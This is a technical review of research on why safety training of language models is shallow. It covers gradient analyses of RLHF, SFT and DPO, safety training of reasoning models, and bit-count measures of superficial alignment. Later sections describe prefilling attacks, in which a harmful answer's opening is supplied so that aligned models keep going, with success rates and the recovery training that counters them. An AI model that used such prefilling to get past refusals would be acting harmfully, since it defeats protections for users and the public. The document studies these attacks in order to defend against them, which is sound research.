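Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward reflects people's preferences between answers. Young represents the judgement as a harm value between 0 and 1 for the complete answer. Training minimises

λ × (average harm) + (KL divergence from the base model)

where λ sets how much weight harm gets. The second term keeps the model from drifting far from its base.

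While the model is writing, the expected harm of the finished answer keeps changing. Let hₜ be the average harm over all the ways the model might continue after token t. It starts at the overall average, h₀, and ends at the actual harm of the finished answer. Young proves that position t contributes the following to the gradient of the average harm:

Gₜ = average over earlier text of Cov(hₜ, sₜ)

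Here sₜ is the token's score in the statistical sense, the gradient of the log of its probability with respect to the weights. Moving the weights slightly in that direction makes the token more probable. The covariance measures whether a given movement of the weights makes the tokens that raise expected harm more probable.

The proof starts from the standard identity that the gradient of the average harm equals the average of the harm multiplied by the sum of all the tokens' scores. The harm of an answer is h₀ plus the change in expected harm that each token causes. When the model reaches token t, the changes from earlier tokens are already fixed and the scores at t average to zero, so the products of the two average to zero. The changes from later tokens average to zero whichever token the model picks at t, so their products with the score at t also average to zero. Only the product of token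 t's score and the change that token t itself causes is left.

If every possible token at a position leads to the same expected harm, the covariance there is zero, and this part of the training does not favour any of them. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the last position where the choice of token can still affect harm. Positions after it contribute nothing to the gradient.

Most positions will matter a little, so Young also defines the harm information Iₜ, the average squared change in expected harm at position t. The values of Iₜ over a whole answer add up to the variance of harm. The size of the gradient at position t is at most a constant times √Iₜ.

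A two-token answer shows how this works. Suppose the model opens by complying 70% of the time, and a compliant opening always leads to a harmful answer while a refusing one never does. Expected harm starts at 0.7 and moves to either 1 or 0 at the first token. The harm information there is

I₁ = 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

The second token cannot change anything, so I₂ = 0.

Now suppose that one in ten responses with a compliant opening becomes a refusal at the second token. Expected harm after a compliant opening is then 0.9, so average harm is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

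| | First token settles harm | One compliant opening in ten turns back |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm before the first token | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Expected harm after a compliant opening | 1 | 0.9 |
| Harm information, first token | 0.21 | 0.170 |
| Harm information, second token | 0 | 0.063 |

In the second case, training has something to work with at the second token, because the choice made there still matters.

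Young shows that when λ is small, the trained model's KL divergence at each position is at most of the order of λ²Iₜ. The divergence should therefore be large only where harm is still undecided, as in the measured curves. On this account, shallow alignment is the best solution to the training objective, so neither more data nor better optimisation would deepen it. Developers would have to change the objective, for instance by also rewarding the model for returning to a refusal after a harmful start.

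#### Supervised and preference training

SFT has no reward that the first few tokens could determine. It trains the model to reproduce every token of a refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why SFT might still change some token positions more than others.

Their argument depends on a property they call autoregressive consistency. After enough tokens of an answer, the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. The experiment with supplied openings suggests that something similar holds for refusals, because base models continue a refusal once they are given its opening.

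In SFT, each example pushes up the correct token's score with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 10%, the push is 0.9. If a token late in the refusal has a probability of 99%, the push is 0.01. The model can already write the later part, so training has little to correct there.

Lyu and colleagues show that, under their assumption, the gradient of the next-token probabilities at late positions is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is an upper limit on how strongly the weights can affect the scores. The early positions then supply most of the training signal.

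The same argument applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In safety training, the pair is a refusal and a harmful answer. The base model predicts the later tokens of both answers well, so those tokens contribute little to the weight update. Training therefore lowers the probability of the start of the harmful answer but hardly lowers that of its continuation.

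A theorem extends the result from one gradient step to many. Each step leaves the late predictions nearly unchanged, so their gradient is still small at the next step. The theorem requires a learning rate that is small enough given the number of steps and the size of the gradients. This restricts it to training that moves the weights a short way, so it may not cover long or aggressive safety training.

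### Do the assumptions hold?

Both derivations correctly imply that training on refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer should extend the effect of safety training beyond the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues found higher divergence at later tokens after adding such examples. But each derivation's strongest conclusion depends on an assumption that real models only partly meet.

#### Is harm settled early?

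Young's gradient is zero only if the first few tokens fully determine how harmful the response is. The table of openings shows that two words are not enough. After "I cannot", base Llama still gave a harmful answer to 16.4% of requests, compared with 2.1% after the longer apology. Lyu and colleagues also found that attackers could make two aligned models abandon a refusal already under way in more than 75% of cases.

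A weaker version of Young's argument holds without complete certainty. In the earlier case, the model turns back after one compliant opening in ten. If training adjusts the log-odds of the two choices separately, the gradient of average harm is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.189 for the first choice and 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.063 for the second, a ratio of three to one. Once training has reduced compliant openings from 70% to 5%, the gradients are 0.043 and 0.0045, a ratio of more than nine to one. The model now rarely reaches the second choice, so it has few chances to learn from it.

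Qi and colleagues had made this point informally about RL. It supports the claim that ordinary training favours the opening. But because the second gradient shrinks without reaching zero, the point does not support Young's stronger claim that such training cannot produce any depth.

Young assumes that the harm value is fixed and known, but developers usually estimate it with a reward model trained on a limited number of human judgements. If the reward model's score depends mainly on the first sentence, the harm horizon will be short even for answers that become dangerous later. The horizon may also differ between requests, so a model could be deeply aligned on requests like those in training but only shallowly aligned on unfamiliar ones.

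#### Do positions have separate weights?

Young's main result about the trained model assumes that each position has its own parameters. In a real language model, the same weights compute every token, so an update that makes "I cannot" more probable at the start may also make it more probable in the middle of an answer. The shift adapters of Gröger and colleagues are an extreme case, since they add the same vector at every token and still produce most of the behaviours tested.

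Young explains in an appendix that, with shared weights, later predictions can differ from the base model's even beyond the harm horizon. Young calls these differences incidental and proves that they are uncorrelated with expected harm. Young therefore predicts that an aligned model will differ from its base late in a harmful answer without becoming more likely to switch to a refusal.

The proof does not fully support that prediction. Beyond the horizon, expected harm is constant by definition, so it has zero covariance with anything. The result would hold even if the shared weights made the model far more likely to refuse in the middle of an answer. If such a refusal prevented harm, the opening would not have determined the expected harm, and the theorem would no longer apply. Experiments are needed to test whether shared weights also make the model refuse at later positions. Young proposes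 a suitable one, which measures both the divergence and the probability of switching to a refusal at each position.

#### Are later tokens almost certain?

Lyu and colleagues checked their assumption on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. They measured the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token. For both refusals and harmful answers, it rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. The theory assumes a value near 1.

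At a probability of 0.5, the push on the correct token's score is 0.5, more than half the 0.9 that an opening with a probability of 0.1 receives. The bound C√(2ε) becomes C, so it no longer shows that later gradients are small. A choice between two tokens responds most strongly to a change in their scores when each has a probability of 0.5.

The number of tokens also matters. One of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals was 325 tokens long. Even if each of the last 320 had a probability of 99%, their pushes would add up to 3.2, compared with 0.9 for the opening. Lyu and colleagues' bound on the total grows with the length of the answer for the same reason.

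They reply that 0.5 is already high for ordinary prose, where many different words would fit. After "I cannot help with", the model may give "that" and "this" similar probabilities, even though a refusal is very likely either way. This defence is reasonable, but it changes the argument, because the later tokens then do produce gradients. Those gradients mostly teach the model which wording to use. They point in many directions and need not add up to a stronger tendency to refuse.

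Making that precise would require grouping tokens by meaning and measuring how certain the model is of each group. Young identifies the same gap, since harm depends on what an answer means and the theory is defined in terms of tokens. Until someone closes it, Lyu and colleagues' mathematics describes an idealised base model, and their measurements support only the looser claim that a base model tends to continue an answer in the direction it has already taken.

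### Models that reason before answering

Llama-2-7B-Chat starts answering immediately. Many newer models first write out a chain of reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens, and whether they will help may be determined only during that reasoning. If training acts where the outcome is not yet determined, as Young argues, its effect on these models may not be greatest at the first token.

#### Moving the decision

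Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, deliberately moved the model's decision to comply or refuse. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to first assess the user's intent in writing, then write the word "comply" or "refuse", and only then reply. In one version of the training, RL rewarded the model for choosing the right word and giving some reply, whatever the reply contained.

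They tested the models on five sets of conversations in which users pursued a harmful goal over several turns. With the instructions alone, Llama's replies were safe in 66.3% of cases on average and Qwen's in 71.8%. After training, these figures rose to 90.4% and 93.4%, but both models also refused more harmless requests. In another test on Llama, only the tokens up to the decision contributed to the gradient. This made the model even more robust but led to somewhat more unnecessary refusals. Training an early choice was evidently enough to change the rest of the reply.

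Ma and colleagues report that the KL divergence between the trained and untrained models extended over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. However, they measured this on answers that the original model had written without any assessment or decision, and they marked where the decision usually falls in a model's own output. They also switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning. The curve therefore shows that the difference is not confined to the first few positions, but it cannot show what happens during an actual assessment.

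In their other, more informative experiment, the researchers replaced the model's assessment and decision with their own and let it write only the reply. When they chose "refuse", even the untrained models replied safely every time, much as base Llama had continued a refusal. When they chose "comply", safety collapsed in the untrained models, but the trained ones remained far safer.

This is hard to reconcile with Young's prediction about late tokens. With the simple reward, the content of the reply did not affect the reward, so the reply lay beyond the horizon. Yet training made the reply safer even after a wrong decision. The same weights produce both the decision and the reply, which probably explains part of the change.

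#### Divergence that lasts

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models with 1.5 to 671 billion weights. They rewarded the models for explicitly assessing the danger of a request, avoiding harmful content in both the reasoning and the answer, and reaching an answer consistent with the assessment. Divergence from the original model stayed high throughout the response on safety data but low on general data. The general-data result, a comparison missing from the 2024 measurements, makes a general change of style an unlikely explanation.

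The choice of reward seems to matter more than whether the model reasons. Sun and colleagues compared their method with GRPO and PPO, two common RL algorithms, using a single reward for whether the response was safe. A benchmark scored the final answer and the reasoning separately.

| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Safe final answers | Reasoning that passed the safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 71.8% | 24.6% |
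| GRPO, single reward | 98.8% | 27.3% |
| PPO, single reward | 97.4% | 46.0% |
| SAVeR² | 98.9% | 77.9% |

All three methods made nearly every answer safe. But GRPO hardly improved the reasoning, so a model can learn to give a safe answer without learning to recognise the danger. This fits the general idea behind Young's result, that training changes the behaviour that the reward depends on.

Some of the same researchers wrote *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), which compares several ways of making reasoning models safe. Two of the models, STAR-1 and SafeChain, were trained on worked examples of safe reasoning, and their divergence from the base model either stayed low throughout or declined steadily as the reasoning grew longer. The paper's own method kept divergence higher. Some reasoning models therefore show much the same pattern as Llama-2-7B-Chat, so reasoning does not guarantee that safety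 training affects later tokens. The evidence for lasting divergence comes from overlapping teams who measured their own methods, and it would be stronger if other researchers replicated it.

#### What a high divergence can hide

A large difference between two models is not always about safety. *EOPSA* (2026) sorts the tokens on which a student model and its teacher disagreed by their role in the text. Those that expressed intent, risk or a change of direction made up 29.0% of the tokens and 48.3% of the divergence, or about 2.3 times as much divergence per token as the rest. But more than half of the divergence came from function words and other stylistic tokens. A divergence curve that stays high over a long chain of reasoning may therefore partly reflect a change in writing style.

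A model whose alignment is deep on average may still fall back on its base model's behaviour in particular answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examines models trained to reason about safety before they answer. When these models gave an unsafe answer, their last hidden state resembled the base model's more closely than when they answered safely. The average divergence of an answer also tended to differ between safe and unsafe answers, but it was too noisy to separate them cleanly.

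In reasoning models, then, training still concentrates on the choices that determine the reward, but those choices can come anywhere in the text, so "the first few tokens" is too narrow a description.

### An explanation of refusals

Shallow safety alignment is a claim about refusals. In the version of their paper published in 2025, Qi and colleagues say that it does not account for every weakness of safety training, let alone every change that fine-tuning can make.

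Part of the pattern extends beyond safety. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Lin and colleagues that the differences between aligned and base models generally shrink as an answer gets longer. An opening can set an answer's tone or format as well as its willingness to help. But Lin and colleagues' finding is about where predictions differ, and doesn't show that the opening determines the quality of the rest.

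In many tasks, the first steps are not the most important. Young's formulas work equally well with correctness in place of harm. Suppose a maths problem takes two steps, the model gets each right 70% of the time, and the answer is correct only if both are. The chance of a correct answer starts at 0.49, then rises to 0.7 if the first step is right or falls to 0 if it is wrong. The information is 0.103 at the first step and 0.147 at the second. The second step matters more, so we should expect RL to train it.

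The same holds for the multi-step procedures that Dennis and colleagues tested. The LoRA models skipped some of the decisions in those procedures, and no choice of opening words would have supplied them. An arbitrary cipher, like the one Gröger and colleagues used, requires the model to apply the correct rule at every letter. Even a persona can begin after the first token, since two of their base models started normally before switching to pirate speech.

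## Are these one explanation? Comparing them in bits

The explanations so far count different things: training examples, free parameters, directions in a matrix, and tokens at the start of an answer. They could be rival causes or several measurements of one fact. Comparing them requires a common unit, and bits are the natural choice. We can measure how long a message, in bits, someone with a copy of the base model would need to turn it into the adapted one. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) built a definition on this idea in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They argue that few examples, few parameters and a good prompt are all evidence that a short message is enough.

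### Task complexity, with and without a model

A task, in their sense, consists of a set of possible inputs, a probability for each, and a rule that scores answers. For school maths, the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The complexity of a task T at a score δ is

C(T, δ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

A program that solves 90% of school maths problems on its own would have to contain everything it needs to read English and calculate, so it would presumably be very long. Now let the program read the weights θ of a pretrained model for free. The shortest length becomes C(T, δ | θ), and the saving is the information that the model contains about the task:

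I = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

The superficial alignment hypothesis then claims that many useful tasks are complex without a model, but that a short program can reach a high score on them when it has access to one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot score against program length rather than setting thresholds for "short" and "high".

The definition requires that the task be complex without a model, which matters for refusals. A program that prints "I cannot" for every input gets a perfect score on a list of harmful requests and needs no model. Refusing becomes a complex task only if the test also includes harmless requests that the program has to answer. Answering harmful requests takes knowledge, so the definition fits removing refusals better than installing them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using it to measure how much easier an unsafe task becomes when a model's weights are released.

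### How data, adapters and prompts become programs

No procedure can compute the exact complexity of every task. But the length of any program that performs a task is an upper limit on that task's complexity, so the researchers built three types of program and measured their lengths.

| Method | What the program carries | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Compressed training examples | Decompresses them, fine-tunes the model on them, then answers |
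| Adapter | The trained numbers, usually at 16 bits each | Adds them to the model, then answers |
| Prompt | Compressed worked examples, sometimes with instructions | Puts them before the question, then answers |

The program's length is the size of a Python script plus the file it loads. This doesn't include the work of finding the program. For example, training an adapter for school maths took as many as 395,000 examples, but the program includes only the adapter, not the examples.

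The model itself compresses the text. A text to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with 50% probability takes one bit and a token with 0.1% probability takes about ten. Examples that the model already predicts well therefore take few bits to send.

### What the programs cost

The researchers tested base versions of SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and Olmo3, with 7 and 32 billion. Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K maths problems. The researchers scored English-to-French translation with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

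| Base model and task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | 1.2 × 10⁶ bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B, translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 BLEU, up from 22.63 |
| Olmo3-7B, GSM8K | 5 × 10⁶ bits (0.6 megabytes) | 67.6%, its maximum |
| SmolLM3, GSM8K | 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4%, its maximum |

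Even the smallest of these figures is mostly overhead. The script that runs the model without adapting it takes 2,952 bits, so whatever raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2% fits into about 1,400 more bits, or 176 bytes. Raising the score another six percentage points required a program 275 times as long.

These short programs work only because of pretraining. With the same methods, an Olmo3-7B with random weights scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K.

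Prompts generally gave the best scores among the shortest programs, training examples in the middle range, and adapters among the longest. This is the strongest case for a single explanation, because results that looked like separate arguments are points on one curve, and each method is a way of finding short programs of a certain length. The researchers also tried combining the data and adapter methods by sending a few examples along with numbers that set how strongly each batch of them changes each layer. If the two methods had saved different kinds of information, the combination might have beaten both. It didn't, but the researchers say this may only reflect how they combined them.

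#### After post-training

The curves look very different after post-training, the further training developers use to turn a base model into an aligned one. In post-trained models, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits brought little further gain. SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K rose from 58.4% to 82.8%.

Part of this may come from practice, since the post-training data for both model families included training examples for GSM8K and for IFEval, the test of instruction following. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this, and they repeated the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, to separate out the effect of practice.

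Whatever the task, part of the saving comes from not counting the bits in θ, which the program can read. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion different tokens, about 150 gigabytes of text, and anything the model learned from them is now in θ.

### Earlier results in the same unit

The same conversion works for the results in the previous sections. The figures below count only the bits one would have to send in addition to the model and the code.

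| Change | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace for RoBERTa-Large on MRPC | 207 parameters × 32 bits | 828 bytes |
| TinyLoRA for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K | 13 parameters × 16 bits | 26 bytes |
| Shift adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43,008 parameters × 16 bits | 86 kilobytes |
| Rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B | 3 million parameters × 16 bits | 6 megabytes |
| 100 harmful examples for Llama-2-7B-Chat | about 30,000 tokens × 1 bit | about 4 kilobytes |
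| "I apologize, but I cannot" as an opening | about 7 tokens × 15 bits | about 13 bytes |

The figure for the harmful examples assumes 300-token answers and about one bit per token, which is Thinking Machines Lab's rule of thumb for how far language models compress typical training text. The figure for the opening allows 15 bits per token, enough to pick any of the 32,000 tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary.

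The sizes range from 13 bytes to 6 megabytes, and low-rank updates are by far the largest. Even a rank-1 update, though small compared with the model, takes many bytes to store. Updates of equal size also aren't equally useful. Morris and colleagues found that, for the same number of bytes, TinyLoRA did better with fewer parameters at 32 bits each than with more at 16.

### How many bits does reinforcement learning supply?

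Instead of measuring the finished update, one can count the information that training delivers. Thinking Machines Lab used such a count to predict that rank 1 would be enough for RL. In SFT, every token of an example answer carries information. In policy-gradient RL, the update for a sampled answer is the product of two things: the gradient of the answer's log-probability, and a number called the advantage, which measures how far the reward was above or below average. The model wrote the answer itself, so the gradient contains nothing new about what the reward favours. All of that information comes through the advantage. If the advantage can take B different values, then

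information per answer ≤ entropy of the advantage ≤ log₂ B

When answers are graded only as right or wrong, each one provides about one bit of information. The run on the MATH dataset used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so it provided at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, a figure Thinking Machines Lab takes from earlier work, the adapter could hold 6 million bits, about 19 times what the run provided.

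A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, and it carries that much only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 2% it carries 0.14 bits, and if the model always fails it carries none, which is consistent with the failure of RL on the weaker models that Kulkarni and colleagues tested. The one-bit limit also applies only to policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that learned to predict its surroundings could gain much more information per answer.

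The argument explains why an adapter with millions of parameters has more capacity than it needs, but not why 13 parameters were enough. Morris and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems in three passes, with four answers per problem in each pass. The resulting 90,000 rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, while 13 parameters at 16 bits each hold at most 208. The behaviour must therefore need far less information than the rewards could supply.

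#### Measuring what an adapter can hold

Tan, Du and Feng (2026) tested both halves of this comparison in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* To measure capacity, they trained adapters to memorise sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a set of 2,048. A random sequence takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits to encode, so if the trained model can encode it in fewer, the saving must come from information stored in the adapter. On a small model, LoRA stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, and full fine-tuning stored 3.95. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5, close to the estimate of 2. Capacity also depended on where the adapter was placed. With about 37,000 parameters each, an adapter on the MLP stored 3.06 bits per parameter and one on attention stored 2.03.

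When training could also adjust the scale of the output scores, an adapter stored slightly more on a network with random weights than on a pretrained one. So pretraining does not increase how much an update can store. If small updates do more in a pretrained model, it must be because they have less left to store.

Tan and colleagues then trained the same adapter by SFT and by RL on three-digit addition. At equal accuracy, SFT stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples. They also planted secret numbers in some training answers. SFT stored 92% of the bits of two-digit secrets and 60% of the bits of eight-digit ones. RL stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a secret and so earned no reward for it. These results support the argument that SFT stores more information than RL, but the answers were so short that we can infer little about the ratio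 for long chains of reasoning.

High capacity does not guarantee learning either, since the adapters that failed in Kazakov and Javat's RL runs were the ones with the most capacity.

### Two objections to superficiality

#### More examples keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, read the hypothesis as predicting that a few examples would bring a model to its best score. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-step questions. Scores followed a power law, so each doubling of the examples multiplied the score by about the same factor.

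They also sorted the mistakes that Llama-3 models made on maths and multi-step questions. Formatting stopped improving much after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling. Judging answers on general quality can hide this difference. A Llama-3-8B trained on the 1,000 examples from *LIMA* solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems, while one trained on 1,000 maths examples solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the answers, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the maths model's 0.24%.

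Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a claim about complexity must include a target score. A task can require only a short program to reach 72% but a long one to reach 80%, as GSM8K does for Olmo3-32B. This reconciles the findings, since a curve of score against number of examples is also a curve of score against program length. But it also weakens the hypothesis. Unlike "a few examples are enough", the claim that "short programs reach fairly high scores on many tasks" is hard to refute until someone specifies how short and how high.

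#### Changing only the last layer is not enough for reasoning

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, defined "superficial" knowledge by where it sits in the model. They froze all of a base Llama-2 model except its output layer, which turns the last hidden state into token scores, and trained that layer to match the aligned model's token probabilities. Anything the base model gained must come from choosing tokens differently, because all the earlier computation is unchanged.

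| Llama-2-7B | Base | New output layer | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-answer rate (AdvBench) | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |

The new output layer reproduced all of the improvement in safety, but only an average of 58% of the gain in mathematics across the 7- and 13-billion-weight models. In one example, the model laid out the steps of a sum as the aligned model did but still added them up wrongly. The base and aligned models differed most over about the first ten tokens, where the new layer removed nearly all of the difference. Later differences were harder to remove. Chen and colleagues also extracted a correction from the 7-billion-weight model that works on token scores alone. Adding it to the 13-billion-weight base model cut the harmful-answer rate from 80% to 0%.

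Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that training only the output layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, and that they see no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to what a linear layer can read out. They are right about length. The output layer of Llama-2-7B has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which take up 262 megabytes at 16 bits. But the length does not affect Chen and colleagues' finding that a change at the last step of the computation can produce refusals and cannot fully produce arithmetic, because they measured where a change is sufficient, not how long it is.

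### Why a common unit does not give a common cause

The lengths are upper limits, and some are very loose. SmolLM3's 5 × 10¹⁰ bits are about the size of the whole model at 16 bits per weight, so that program apparently contains every fine-tuned weight. Other researchers have compressed the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base to about one bit per weight, which would be 3 × 10⁹ bits for SmolLM3. The compressed training set is only 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program that contained the training set and repeated the training exactly would produce the same model and be less than a thousandth as long as the SmolLM3 program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the size of the training set to criticise the one-bit method, but the same criticism applies even more strongly to their own largest figure.

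The program lengths also depend on the software, because the programs can call any Python library, whose code isn't counted. In theory, changing the language or libraries changes the complexity of any task by at most a fixed amount, but this amount can be many times 4,358 bits. Comparisons between programs in the same setup are therefore more reliable than the absolute lengths.

The figures also come from different starting models. The 828 bytes adapt RoBERTa, the 545 bytes adapt a base Olmo3, and the 26 bytes adapt an instruction-trained Qwen. Complexity depends on the starting model θ, so these figures cannot show that TinyLoRA is more efficient than a prompt.

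The byte counts for random subspaces and TinyLoRA also omit the random matrices that turn a few numbers into weight changes. A computer can regenerate these from a seed, so sending them takes few bits, but choosing a good seed also conveys information. Gan and Isola, for example, generated each random weight change they tried from a seed. Naming one seed out of 5,000 takes about 12 bits, and naming the 50 they kept takes about 400 bits, or 50 bytes. Such choices are unreliable, however. Gröger and colleagues tried 300 random changes on GSM8K, kept the 20 best and tested them on new problems. Some of the kept changes still helped in 12 of 18 models, but on average only a fifth of them did. Seeds matter in ordinary training as well. Kazakov and Javat ran full fine-tuning with three different seeds and got 77.3%, 77.7% and 64.5%.

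The main weakness of the argument that these are one explanation is that a short program can produce an update that is neither low-rank nor confined to a few tokens. The seeds also show this, because a 12-bit message can change all of a model's weights, at full rank, and with them the probabilities of every token. The six-step experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat adjusted all the weights too, and its 100 examples would fit into a few kilobytes.

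### Cost and mechanism

The number of examples and the number of free dimensions used to change a model's behaviour both put an upper limit on how much information the new behaviour needs beyond what the model and the training method supply. Vergara-Browne and colleagues are right that the two measure the same thing in this sense, but neither measures what the change does inside the network.

Low rank mainly limits the shape of an update. It becomes a claim about mechanism when researchers identify which inputs activate a direction and what that direction adds to the output, as Wang and colleagues did for the cautious model.

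The behaviour takes few bits to bring out because the pretrained model already holds it, and the scores of the randomly initialised models support this explanation. But the explanation alone doesn't specify the mechanism, because a model could hold a behaviour in many forms. The shift adapter makes it more specific by showing that, for the behaviours where the adapter works, a constant shift is enough to bring the behaviour out.

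Shallow safety alignment is the claim that the change in behaviour occurs in the first few tokens of a refusal. This is a claim about mechanism, and it implies nothing about how many weights must change. Even exact bit counts would not show whether it is true, because 100 examples take up the same few kilobytes whether they alter the opening of an answer or all of it. Researchers have to intervene in the answer itself to find out which they alter.

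## What happens when the start of the answer is supplied

In prefilling experiments, researchers give an aligned model the start of a harmful answer and count how often it refuses to continue. Because prefilling changes the answer directly, it can test claims that bit counts do not settle.

### What each explanation predicts

If safety training changes only how an answer starts, an aligned model that is given the start should continue much as its base model would. The gradient arguments of Young and of Lyu and colleagues also imply this. Training the model to refuse later in the answer should help, and the protection should extend about as far into the answer as the training did.

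If the pretrained model holds both behaviours and the context selects one, a harmful start should also lead to a harmful answer, because text that begins with compliance usually continues that way. But a strong enough cue for refusal should make the model stop at any point in a harmful answer, without any change to the weights.

The dimension and rank of an update do not predict how far into an answer its effect reaches. An update with thirteen trained numbers, or one of rank 1, could make a model refuse only at the first token or at every token. The shift adapter adds its vector at every position, so even a tiny update can affect tokens deep into an answer. A full-rank update can still have most of its effect on the opening. Prefilling results therefore cannot confirm or refute the first two explanations.

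The other two both predict that prefilling will work. They differ over what brings the refusal back.

### Llama-2-7B-Chat and recovery training

Qi and colleagues ran the test in 2024 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the 330 harmful requests and ready-made harmful answers they had used to measure divergence. Without a supplied start, the model answered almost none of the requests.

| Tokens supplied | Harmful-answer rate, original model | After recovery training |
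|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

In the original model, supplying five tokens had about three-quarters of the effect of supplying forty, and the rate hardly rose between 20 and 40, as the first-token account predicts. The account also implies that the model should behave like its base model once given a harmful start, but the results fit this less well. Base Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of these requests with no start supplied, and a harmful start should raise that figure if it has any effect. The aligned model levelled off at 57.0%, so some of its safety training probably acts after the opening. It may act through the hidden states of the request, which every later token can attend to and where LoRA adapters for other behaviours have most of their effect. Giving the base model the same 40 tokens would show how much resistance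 remains in the aligned model.

The right-hand column shows the result of training on texts in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. Qi and colleagues used 256 sets of three texts: a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. For each set, the training program drew a number k, showed the model the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and trained it to predict the refusal from there. The program minimised

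0.2 × average of −log p(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens) + 0.8 × average of −log p(original answer | harmless request)

The first term counts only the refusal tokens, so the model does not learn to write the harmful ones. The second term uses ordinary instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers, which keeps its behaviour on harmless requests stable. Half the time k was 0, which amounts to ordinary refusal training. Otherwise it was drawn uniformly from 1 to 100.

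The model stayed about as useful as before, winning 49.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8%. Two other kinds of attack, which supply no part of the answer, also succeeded less often on the same requests, with rates falling from 36.5% to 18.4% and from 54.9% to 11.3%.

The repair's success only weakly supports the first-token account, because training on the situation used in the test would probably help whatever the cause. The small amount of training needed is stronger evidence. In one pass through the data, only one or two refusals would begin at any particular position between 1 and 100 (256 × 0.5 / 100 ≈ 1.3), so the model must have learned something that carries over from one position to the next, such as refusing when the text so far is harmful. It could already write refusals, so the examples only had to teach it to begin one in an unusual place. The repair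 is another small update with a large effect, this time towards safety.

### How much a recovery penalty can do

Young calculated what an ideal version of such training would achieve. The training objective gets an extra penalty at each position where the model, partway through a harmful text, fails to start a refusal. Beyond the point where ordinary training has any effect, the best response to a penalty of strength β is to shift the log-odds of turning back by exactly that amount:

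new log-odds = base model's log-odds + β

Suppose the base model has a 2% probability of turning back at some position. The odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. A penalty of β = 4 multiplies them by e⁴ ≈ 54.6, giving odds of 1.11 and a probability of 1.11/2.11, or about 53%. This change raises the KL divergence from the base model at that position from zero to about 2 bits.

The result depends heavily on how likely the base model is to switch to a refusal. If it would do so only once in a million times, the same penalty raises the rate to about 55 in a million, and reaching 50% would take a β of nearly 14. Recovery may therefore be hard to train deep inside a harmful answer, where a refusal is a very unlikely continuation.

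Young also multiplies the penalty by a discount factor for each further token, so it fades with depth. With a factor of 0.99, a penalty of 4 at the first token shrinks to about 1.5 a hundred tokens later, where it raises a 2% chance to only 8%. This ideal solution again treats positions as independent, so a real network may fall short of it at some positions and spread its training to others.

### Beyond the trained positions

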